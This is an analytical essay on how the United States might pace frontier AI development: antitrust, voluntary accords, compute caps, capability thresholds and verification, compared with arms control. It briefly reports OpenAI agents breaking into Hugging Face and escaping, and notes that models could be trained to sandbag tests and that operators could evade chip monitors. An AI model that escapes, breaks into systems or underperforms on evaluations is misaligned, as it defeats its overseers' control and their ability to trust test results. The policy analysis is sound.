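Private ownership also means that many people lose money when the work slows. In July 2026 about 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth depended on the same shares, according to Axios. If those shares fell by a quarter and all others held their value, the whole market would fall by a tenth. Martin reports that AI shares fell in September, in the days after the companies' leaders called for a slower pace, and cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. No weapons programme that a state gave up had so many people's savings invested in it.

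The companies also need investors. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported at the end of September that Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Such prices are hard to justify to shareholders without rapid growth. Still, the companies can resist this pressure. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit.

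Staff can leave a slow company for a faster one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and competitors that pay their best engineers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. But competition for staff can also reward caution. According to Amodei, many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that it works best for the company in the lead. A company that slowed enough to lose the lead would therefore lose some of its influence over the others.

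Companies can lobby against rules or for rules that suit them. Before the June order, the administration had considered a 90-day review, and one proposal would have treated AI models somewhat like new medicines. The final version was voluntary and allowed 30 days. The Internet Governance Project notes that this pleased advocates of market-led development. Karpf is more worried about companies that ask for regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei's proposals would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has.

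A company might also move abroad, which an army laboratory cannot do. In the 1990s some American firms had encryption software written overseas to escape export rules. Frontier AI would be harder to move because it needs enormous data centres as well as programmers. A company with American owners, staff and customers would also remain within reach of American law. Relocation is probably more useful as a lobbying threat than as a practical plan, at least while most of the best chips and data centres are in the United States or under its influence.

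### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, but not for governments. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

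The suit may well fail. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs must offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar public statements are not enough. The complaint also cites the July statement by AI employees, but that was a request to the government, which competitors may generally petition together.

The plaintiffs' theory still matters for unilateral slowing. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. If the plaintiffs are right, the companies may not legally agree to slow down together, as they say they want to, but each may still slow down alone, which they say competition rules out.

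Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies could begin without an exemption. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That report describes a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's essay requested. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some critics of the industry agree with him, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

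Antitrust specialists are less worried about it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts on the business group's panel opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, and courts could reject the same defence for an agreement to slow AI.

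Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Companies could also use government-sponsored voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act. But both the letters and the agreements need officials willing to help, and few in the Trump administration seemed to be. A statute requiring every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

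### What companies have done alone

A company can slow down without any of this, and two leading companies have shown some restraint. OpenAI paused its own training in July 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and paused again in September after another escape, as Fortune reported. That spring, Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from general release and offered it to selected organisations and the government. These decisions cost money and deserve some credit. But OpenAI had evidently resumed training between its two pauses, and holding back a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one.

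A standing promise would count for more, and Anthropic used to have one. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. That commitment was the closest thing the AI industry has had to a renunciation, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, before any law or treaty had made them permanent.

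In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators lasting access to its work, and it has since begun working with them. In November Amodei said that the company had taken first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he has proposed, and that it hoped to formalise them over time. He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, which leaves that judgment with the company.

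Karpf objects that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, which were not strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei defends the company by arguing that its influence depends on staying near the front, and that it has sometimes given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission. However, the same argument would excuse a company that never slowed down.

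Karpf also doubts that voluntary inspection can work. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also expects that evaluators who earn much less than the people they inspect will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

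### The White House Accord

The government's main answer to these worries was another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

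1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes making sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved and receives their reports.

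The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

Trump accurately called the accord "morally binding", since it creates no new regulatory requirements, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu reports. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might face legal action for deceiving its customers, but that would punish the false claim without obliging the company to slow down.

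Companies have made such promises before. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading companies and then eight more, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Three years later, OpenAI's models were breaking into other companies' systems.

### Why private companies may be easier to stop

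Governments have not always found it easy to close weapons programmes, even ones they owned. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that a CIA officer had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's orders. Russian president Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and Western governments have long doubted that the work stopped. The American nuclear laboratories were reluctant to give up testing permanently. The Clinton administration won them over partly by paying for a large programme of simulations and experiments to maintain the warheads without nuclear explosions.

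Frontier AI companies cannot rely on official secrecy as much as weapons programmes can. Weapons scientists risk prosecution if they discuss their work, whereas more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a public statement in favour of pacing. There are only a few frontier companies, and they are well known. They depend on American courts to enforce their contracts and on local utilities for power, and their managers could face penalties for defying a valid law. A government could also copy the Clinton approach and pay the companies for safety research, which would replace some of their lost income.

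Private ownership therefore makes the decision harder to reach, but perhaps not harder to enforce. If a president has to persuade Congress and then defend the law in court, opponents have many more chances to stop the policy than they had under Nixon. Once the law was in force, a regulator with good access would have fewer places to search than the Senate had in 1975.

### Would it be easier in China?

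Most of China's leading AI developers are private or publicly traded companies too, but the Communist Party has far more power over them. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the government banned companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit, and the largest tutoring firms lost most of their market value. No American president could do either by decree, and a Chinese order to limit training runs would face no serious challenge in court.

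The party may not want to give that order, because it regards AI as a source of national strength, whereas it saw private tutoring as a burden on families. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt models that a company develops but doesn't release that way. China, like the United States, has therefore focused more on release than on research. Regulators also softened the rules before they took effect.

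The Soviet Union owned every part of its biological weapons programme and still enlarged it after signing the ban on such weapons. China's government could slow its AI companies faster than Washington could slow American ones, but it could also let them speed up again without a public vote or a court case. A rival would have reason to trust an American statute more, because Congress would have to repeal it in public.

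## What is there to renounce when AI improves by degrees?

A government that orders AI companies to slow down has to define what they must stop doing. This was usually easy with weapons. When Congress stopped American nuclear tests in 1992, for example, the weapons laboratories had to stop exploding nuclear devices. But AI models improve a little at a time, so a government has to pick a point on a scale and defend it against people who prefer a different one.

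### Why zero is easier to defend than a limit

In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling considered why the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had not used poison gas on the battlefield. He argued that a rule of no gas needs no further definition, whereas a rule that allows some gas leads to disputes about how much, where and against whom. A complete ban also makes any breach obvious, and opponents at home find it harder to weaken because they cannot present the first exception as a small adjustment.

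The United States has pursued both a limit on the size of nuclear tests and a complete ban. In 1974 it agreed with the Soviet Union to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit, many seismologists disagreed, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. When the Clinton administration was deciding its position on a permanent test ban in 1995, some Pentagon officials wanted to keep the right to explosions of up to several hundred tonnes. Clinton chose zero, which left much less room for dispute over whether an explosion was within the limit.

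Even a total ban sometimes needs a definition of what it covers. When Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he did not settle whether the ban included toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that cannot multiply. Some officials wanted to class toxins as chemical weapons and keep them, and Nixon had to extend the ban to them in February 1970.

### Is a nuclear arsenal all or nothing?

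AI Frontiers cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 as support for its claim that the bomb's value is binary. But Iran had no bomb at the time. It had come close enough to one to provoke an attack, so getting close already had large strategic consequences.

Other states have also been somewhere between nuclear-armed and unarmed. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it owns tonnes of separated plutonium and has the engineers to use it. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, described it as peaceful, and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state only in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has an arsenal. Nuclear ability therefore comes in degrees too, and governments track it by estimating breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a bomb starting from what it is permitted to have.

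The sharp line between nuclear and non-nuclear states is partly a convention. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. The convention works because a nuclear explosion is a single, unmistakable event. States could in principle agree on a line for AI too, but they would have no such event to base it on. They also took more than two decades to settle the nuclear line, far longer than most tests of AI stay useful.

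### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models. METR has skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

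p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Even Cotra, who works at METR, underestimated the pace. In January she guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

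A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds less often as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 27 hours. If b is 1, it completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about seven hours and 21 per cent of those that take 100 hours. A regulator who wanted to stop AI at some level would have to choose both a task length and a success rate, and METR's 50 per cent is only a convenient choice.

The measurements are also too rough to support a precise legal limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR's older test had few tasks hard enough for the model. Nobody could have said with confidence whether it had passed a limit of 10, 20 or 50 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty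 about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress each way.

Performance on tests may also be a poor guide to performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's staff found similar weaknesses when they added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. So how advanced AI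 is depends heavily on the kind of work, which gives opponents of any threshold plenty to dispute.

The most likely natural stopping point is the moment when AI can build its successors without people. But Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from writing code that filters data, which models have done for years, to a chain of models that each build the next without human involvement. Developers are already partway along it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase.

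### A limit on training compute

Without a natural line, governments have to draw an artificial one, and the easiest quantity to count is the amount of computation in a training run. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would go further by preventing all training runs above a set threshold. They prefer this to testing models for danger because tests cannot reveal risks that nobody has thought of, and because a regulator can apply a compute limit before the model exists.

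Legislators or a regulator would set a limit on training computation, and the company's computing records would show whether it had complied. The limit would weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If a government caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for any given capability falls threefold a year, then after one year a run at the cap could reach a capability that once required 3 × 10^26 operations.

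| Years after the cap | Equivalent of a run at the cap, using today's methods | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes R times the permitted compute today will come within the limit after log R / log 3 years. That is 2.1 years if it takes ten times the limit and 4.2 years if it takes a hundred times. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that an expert panel lower the limit when a model matches earlier results with less compute. But a limit that falls to a twenty-seventh of its original level in three years would apply to many more developers, and they could lobby against each reduction.

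A fixed cap on training compute still slows progress considerably while it lasts. If training compute would otherwise have quadrupled each year while better methods tripled its effectiveness, effective compute would have grown twelvefold a year. Under the cap it only triples, so a year's progress takes about two years and three months. The cap can therefore pace development, though it can't keep a capability out of reach permanently.

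Another defect of limiting only training runs is that researchers can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, then use what they learn as soon as a large run is allowed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this accumulated progress a "software overhang". It could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when large runs resume, and rivals could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

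### A limit on capability

A capability threshold is closer to what people fear. The regulator would measure how well a model can do things like break into computers and, if the model crossed the threshold, forbid the company to go further until its safeguards had improved. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute.

The people who design and run the tests would in effect decide when the limit applies. Test results are uncertain, as METR's intervals show, and a developer normally has to train a model before anyone can test it. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. If regulators set the threshold low to compensate for these problems, they will stop many harmless models.

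The threshold may also move when it becomes inconvenient. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February was a kind of capability threshold. A legal threshold would be harder to abandon, but its opponents could always ask to raise it a little, since nobody could point to an obvious difference between a 27-hour model and a 30-hour one.

### The August proposal

AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wants to slow AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. In August 2026, it published four rules for pacing American companies, after working on them for about a week. The group would start with a temporary pause as a stopgap, then move to either minimum shares of compute or a limit on which models may do research, but not both. A ceiling on risk would come last because it needs more preparation, though the group considers it the best system if somebody can make it work.

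The government would track the capabilities of the leading models on a common index, preferably including some secret tests that companies could not train for, and would raise or lower the compute shares as needed. Because companies would have to publish their safety research, auditors would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its competitors.

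Under the rule that only older models may automate research, the regulator sets a delay (nine months in the proposal) and enforces it by checking a date, which is about as clear as a line in AI can be. It is harder to decide which updates count as a new model and which tasks count as capabilities research. Staff might also use a newer public model from another company.

Amodei now supports a version of this rule, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could lengthen. In the meantime Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026) scorns the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if six more generations of models separated today's AI from a critical level, as he supposes for the sake of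 argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports similarly modest results from AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and the longer wait is assumed to cover every small improvement from January 2027. Anthropic has also postponed a large training run by six weeks, but in the model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

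The risk ceiling would directly limit the risk itself, which is what everyone wants to limit. The group's example is an existential risk of less than 1 per cent a month, as judged by independent assessors. That is less strict than it looks, because a risk of 1 per cent a month compounds to 11 per cent over a year and 21 per cent over two.

Nobody can measure such a risk the way they can measure a bomb's yield, so estimates of it depend on the assessors' judgment. Companies may look for the most lenient assessors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this. Outsiders may also be unable to check the reasoning. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.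 AI Futures Project itself warns that a system this subjective is vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

### The November proposal

By November the group had settled on capping the share of its compute that a company may use for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that any proposal that really slows AI must either reduce a research input, such as compute or labour, or make companies use it less efficiently. They think compute is the easiest input to track. Each company would log all its computing work, sort it into categories and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

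In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Monitoring for misuse and research that does not advance capabilities each rise from 4 to 11 per cent, and 7 per cent stays idle. The company keeps most of its chips busy and has more to sell, which makes the plan easier to accept than a pause. Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested a similar shift at Meta.

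Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period when AI improves itself very rapidly) by a year. The split in their example would break that cap.

A simple calculation suggests that a year is reasonable if their picture of AI research is right. Suppose that progress depends only on the total compute spent on capabilities research, and that a company's compute grows 2.8-fold a year. If the critical point is n years away at full speed, a cap that cuts the research share from 64 to 15 per cent moves it to T years away, where

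2.8^T − 1 = (64/15) × (2.8^n − 1).

The cap delays the critical point by about ten months if that point is six months away, and by about 13 months if it is a year away. The cap never stops research, because 15 per cent of a growing supply of chips eventually exceeds 64 per cent of today's. At this rate of growth, that takes about 17 months.

The result assumes that compute is what holds research back. If staff and AI agents can make up for missing chips with better ideas, the delay will be shorter. The date of the explosion is even less certain than the delay. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and changed how quickly AI learns to judge which research will prove valuable in practice. This change alone moved the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is considerably longer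 than the delay the cap is supposed to cause.

The estimate also depends on companies obeying the spirit of the cap. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety, but they admit there are many borderline cases. Leicht thinks such limits would be fairly easy to game. A company could also spend the revenue from its additional customers on chips, which would increase the amount of research that 15 per cent represents. The year applies only to companies under the cap, so a country that adopted the cap alone would gain less if foreign developers were close behind.

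Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt, about whether capabilities research is the right thing to limit. In Gan's economic model, a company can do more safety research with compute that would otherwise serve customers, without delaying any new capability. In a scenario that starts with an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, this reduces the chance to 51 per cent, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. That is still a high risk, but if the model is roughly right, what companies do for safety matters more than how much they slow down, and a cap that moves most of the freed compute to customers rather than to safety research misallocates it.

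Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of their plan, and they think a year's delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

### Slowing by degrees

The lack of a clear line also helps a country thinking of acting alone, because it can slow down by degrees instead of choosing between full speed and nothing. It can lower a share of compute from 64 to 50 per cent, see what happens to its companies and rivals, and then go further or turn back. Leicht compares pacing to flattening the curve of an epidemic, where the aim is to keep events within what institutions can handle.

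Governments could also try some weapons policies temporarily. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in August 1985, extended the halt several times, and resumed testing in February 1987 after the United States had declined to join. But a government that slows AI can choose how much progress to give up as well as for how long, whereas the Soviet Union could choose only the length of its halt.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) recommends a trial of this kind for a single company. The company would stop its capabilities research on terms that suit its own teams, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Irving thinks this may be easier than promising to pause once others do, because keeping that promise would mean acting on ambiguous evidence about competitors' intentions.

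Small steps have small effects, as the 14-day wait shows, and a rival has little reason to rely on a policy that could change next month. But small steps also limit the loss if the experiment fails. Lifland estimates that a country that kept up a 60-to-90-day waiting period while nobody followed would reach automated AI research only about two months later than otherwise.

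## Can a country show that it has slowed, or see whether others have?

When the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985, foreign seismologists could tell that it had kept its word, because they would have picked up any sizeable explosion. In 1986 it let a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. A country that slowed its AI companies would have a much harder time proving it. The companies would still fill their data centres and release better models, and only someone inside could tell that they were holding back.

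A country that slows frontier AI alone might want to prove its restraint so that rivals respond to it. It also has to watch its rivals to know how much it can slow without losing its lead. A country that intends to slow whatever others do doesn't need to prove its restraint, and Nixon didn't when he gave up biological weapons. But it still has to watch its rivals unless it doesn't mind being overtaken. The United States failed to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme for years, but this did it little harm because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter Moscow. A country that made a similar mistake about a rival's frontier AI could lose its lead.

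### Why a state may refuse to prove its innocence

Arms races are expensive, and rivals often end them about as strong relative to each other as they began, so both sides should prefer a deal. The usual explanation for why they rarely make one is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating.

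In this model, one state monitors another that might arm. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more effectively, than keep to the deal. If the monitoring state needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they cannot agree, even though both would gain from a deal.

Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition that deters secret cheating is

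[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here τ is the chance that the monitor notices cheating in a given period, and λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in that period. S is what the cheat loses when the deal collapses, G is the gain from a successful effort, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If λ is 10 per cent, τ must be at least 33 per cent, and if λ is 20 per cent, τ must be at least 88 per cent. A technology that advances quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, which makes agreements on AI harder to sustain.

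Letting others verify an arms limit poses little risk to a country's security when the weapon is large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian, and when few other secrets are kept near it. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction, which took years. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

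Iraq is the clearest severe case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that belief helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

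Better procedures can ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later asked for access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

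The three periods that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay for a long time.

Inspecting frontier AI looks fairly risky because a company's most valuable secrets, its weights and training methods, sit on the same computers that an inspector would need to examine. A country that opened its laboratories to a rival's inspectors might give away the lead that allowed it to slow down. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous in open societies and at civilian sites, which helps the United States, where AI companies are private firms that journalists cover closely. China's government is more secretive,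 so it would probably have more to fear from the same inspections.

### What outsiders can see

Nuclear explosions are easy to detect from far away. An international network of about 300 stations monitors the ground, sea and air for waves from explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It works even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it was meant to serve, has never entered into force.

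Fissile material can't be detected in this way, so inspectors keep accounts of it. States declare how much they have and where, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks by counting, weighing and taking samples, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under these safeguards.

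States that wanted a bomb cheated at sites they had not declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA failed to notice, and some of Iraq's were next door to buildings that inspectors visited. After 1991, many states gave the agency wider powers to look for such sites, but it still depends mainly on tips from intelligence services to find them.

An outsider can count some of the inputs to AI in a similar way, but they reveal much less about the result:

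| What an observer wants to know | Evidence available from outside | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a country has | Chipmakers' production and sales records | Smuggled chips |
| Where the large data centres are and how busy | Satellite images and electricity use | What the chips are computing |
| How capable the country's models are | Tests of its released models | Better models that companies keep for internal use |
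| Whether its researchers have found better methods | Publications and informants | Most unpublished research |

Research into better methods is the hardest part of AI development to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common data-centre chip, to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test which ones work at scale, and a large cluster is harder to hide.

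Slowing down is also harder to see than stopping. If a company moves chips from research to serving customers, as it would under the proposed limits on compute shares, its data centres look the same from space and may use about as much electricity. A company that switched its chips off would be easier to check, but it would lose far more money. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice in the 1930s. Banning all motor vehicles would have made it much easier for the great powers to detect secret mechanised armies, but it would have harmed their civilian economies.

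### Evaluators inside the companies

Most proposals for verifying a slowdown therefore put people or instruments inside the companies. Amodei wants embedded evaluators who would examine the training process as well as finished models, and he considers them the key to verifying any promise to pace development. He cites bank supervisors as a precedent. Scher gives a closer one, the full-time inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators.

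This proposal has gone further than the others because Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe already arose when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment. American competitors may trust METR's account of the redacted evidence, but the Chinese government has much less reason to trust an American organisation whose evidence it cannot see.

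In principle, a neutral monitor could solve this problem by telling each side only whether the other was complying. But both sides would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it. That would be hard, because US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy in the 1990s.

### Audits of computing

Larsen and Dean want companies to keep compute records that list the chip-hours each job used, along with details such as who ran it, on which model and with what data. Auditing these records would help stop a company from obeying the rules on most of its chips while breaking them on others that it hides or misreports.

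Small errors in such accounts could matter. In their example of a slowed company, 19 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research and 7 per cent is idle. If the company secretly used the idle chips for research, it would have 37 per cent more research compute than it reported. The auditor would need to check that chips reported as idle were idle, which the company's own records cannot prove.

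### Instruments on the chips

Instruments could supply evidence that doesn't depend on the company's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes three kinds: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. It adds three methods that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each of the six could catch a violation by itself, so a violator would have to evade them all. States could start using the human methods with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect violators to find ways around the instruments until engineers have done much more research.

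Some of that research has since appeared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether the electric current feeding a chip reveals what the chip is doing. Kimpson used a probe to measure the current supplied to one Nvidia chip, and trained a program to recognise permitted work, such as answering users' requests, and flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

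This result is impressive for such a simple instrument, but a data centre would be a much harder test. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with the same rate of false alarms, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could also keep the system from detecting secret training by doing some while the inspectors were recording what permitted work looks like.

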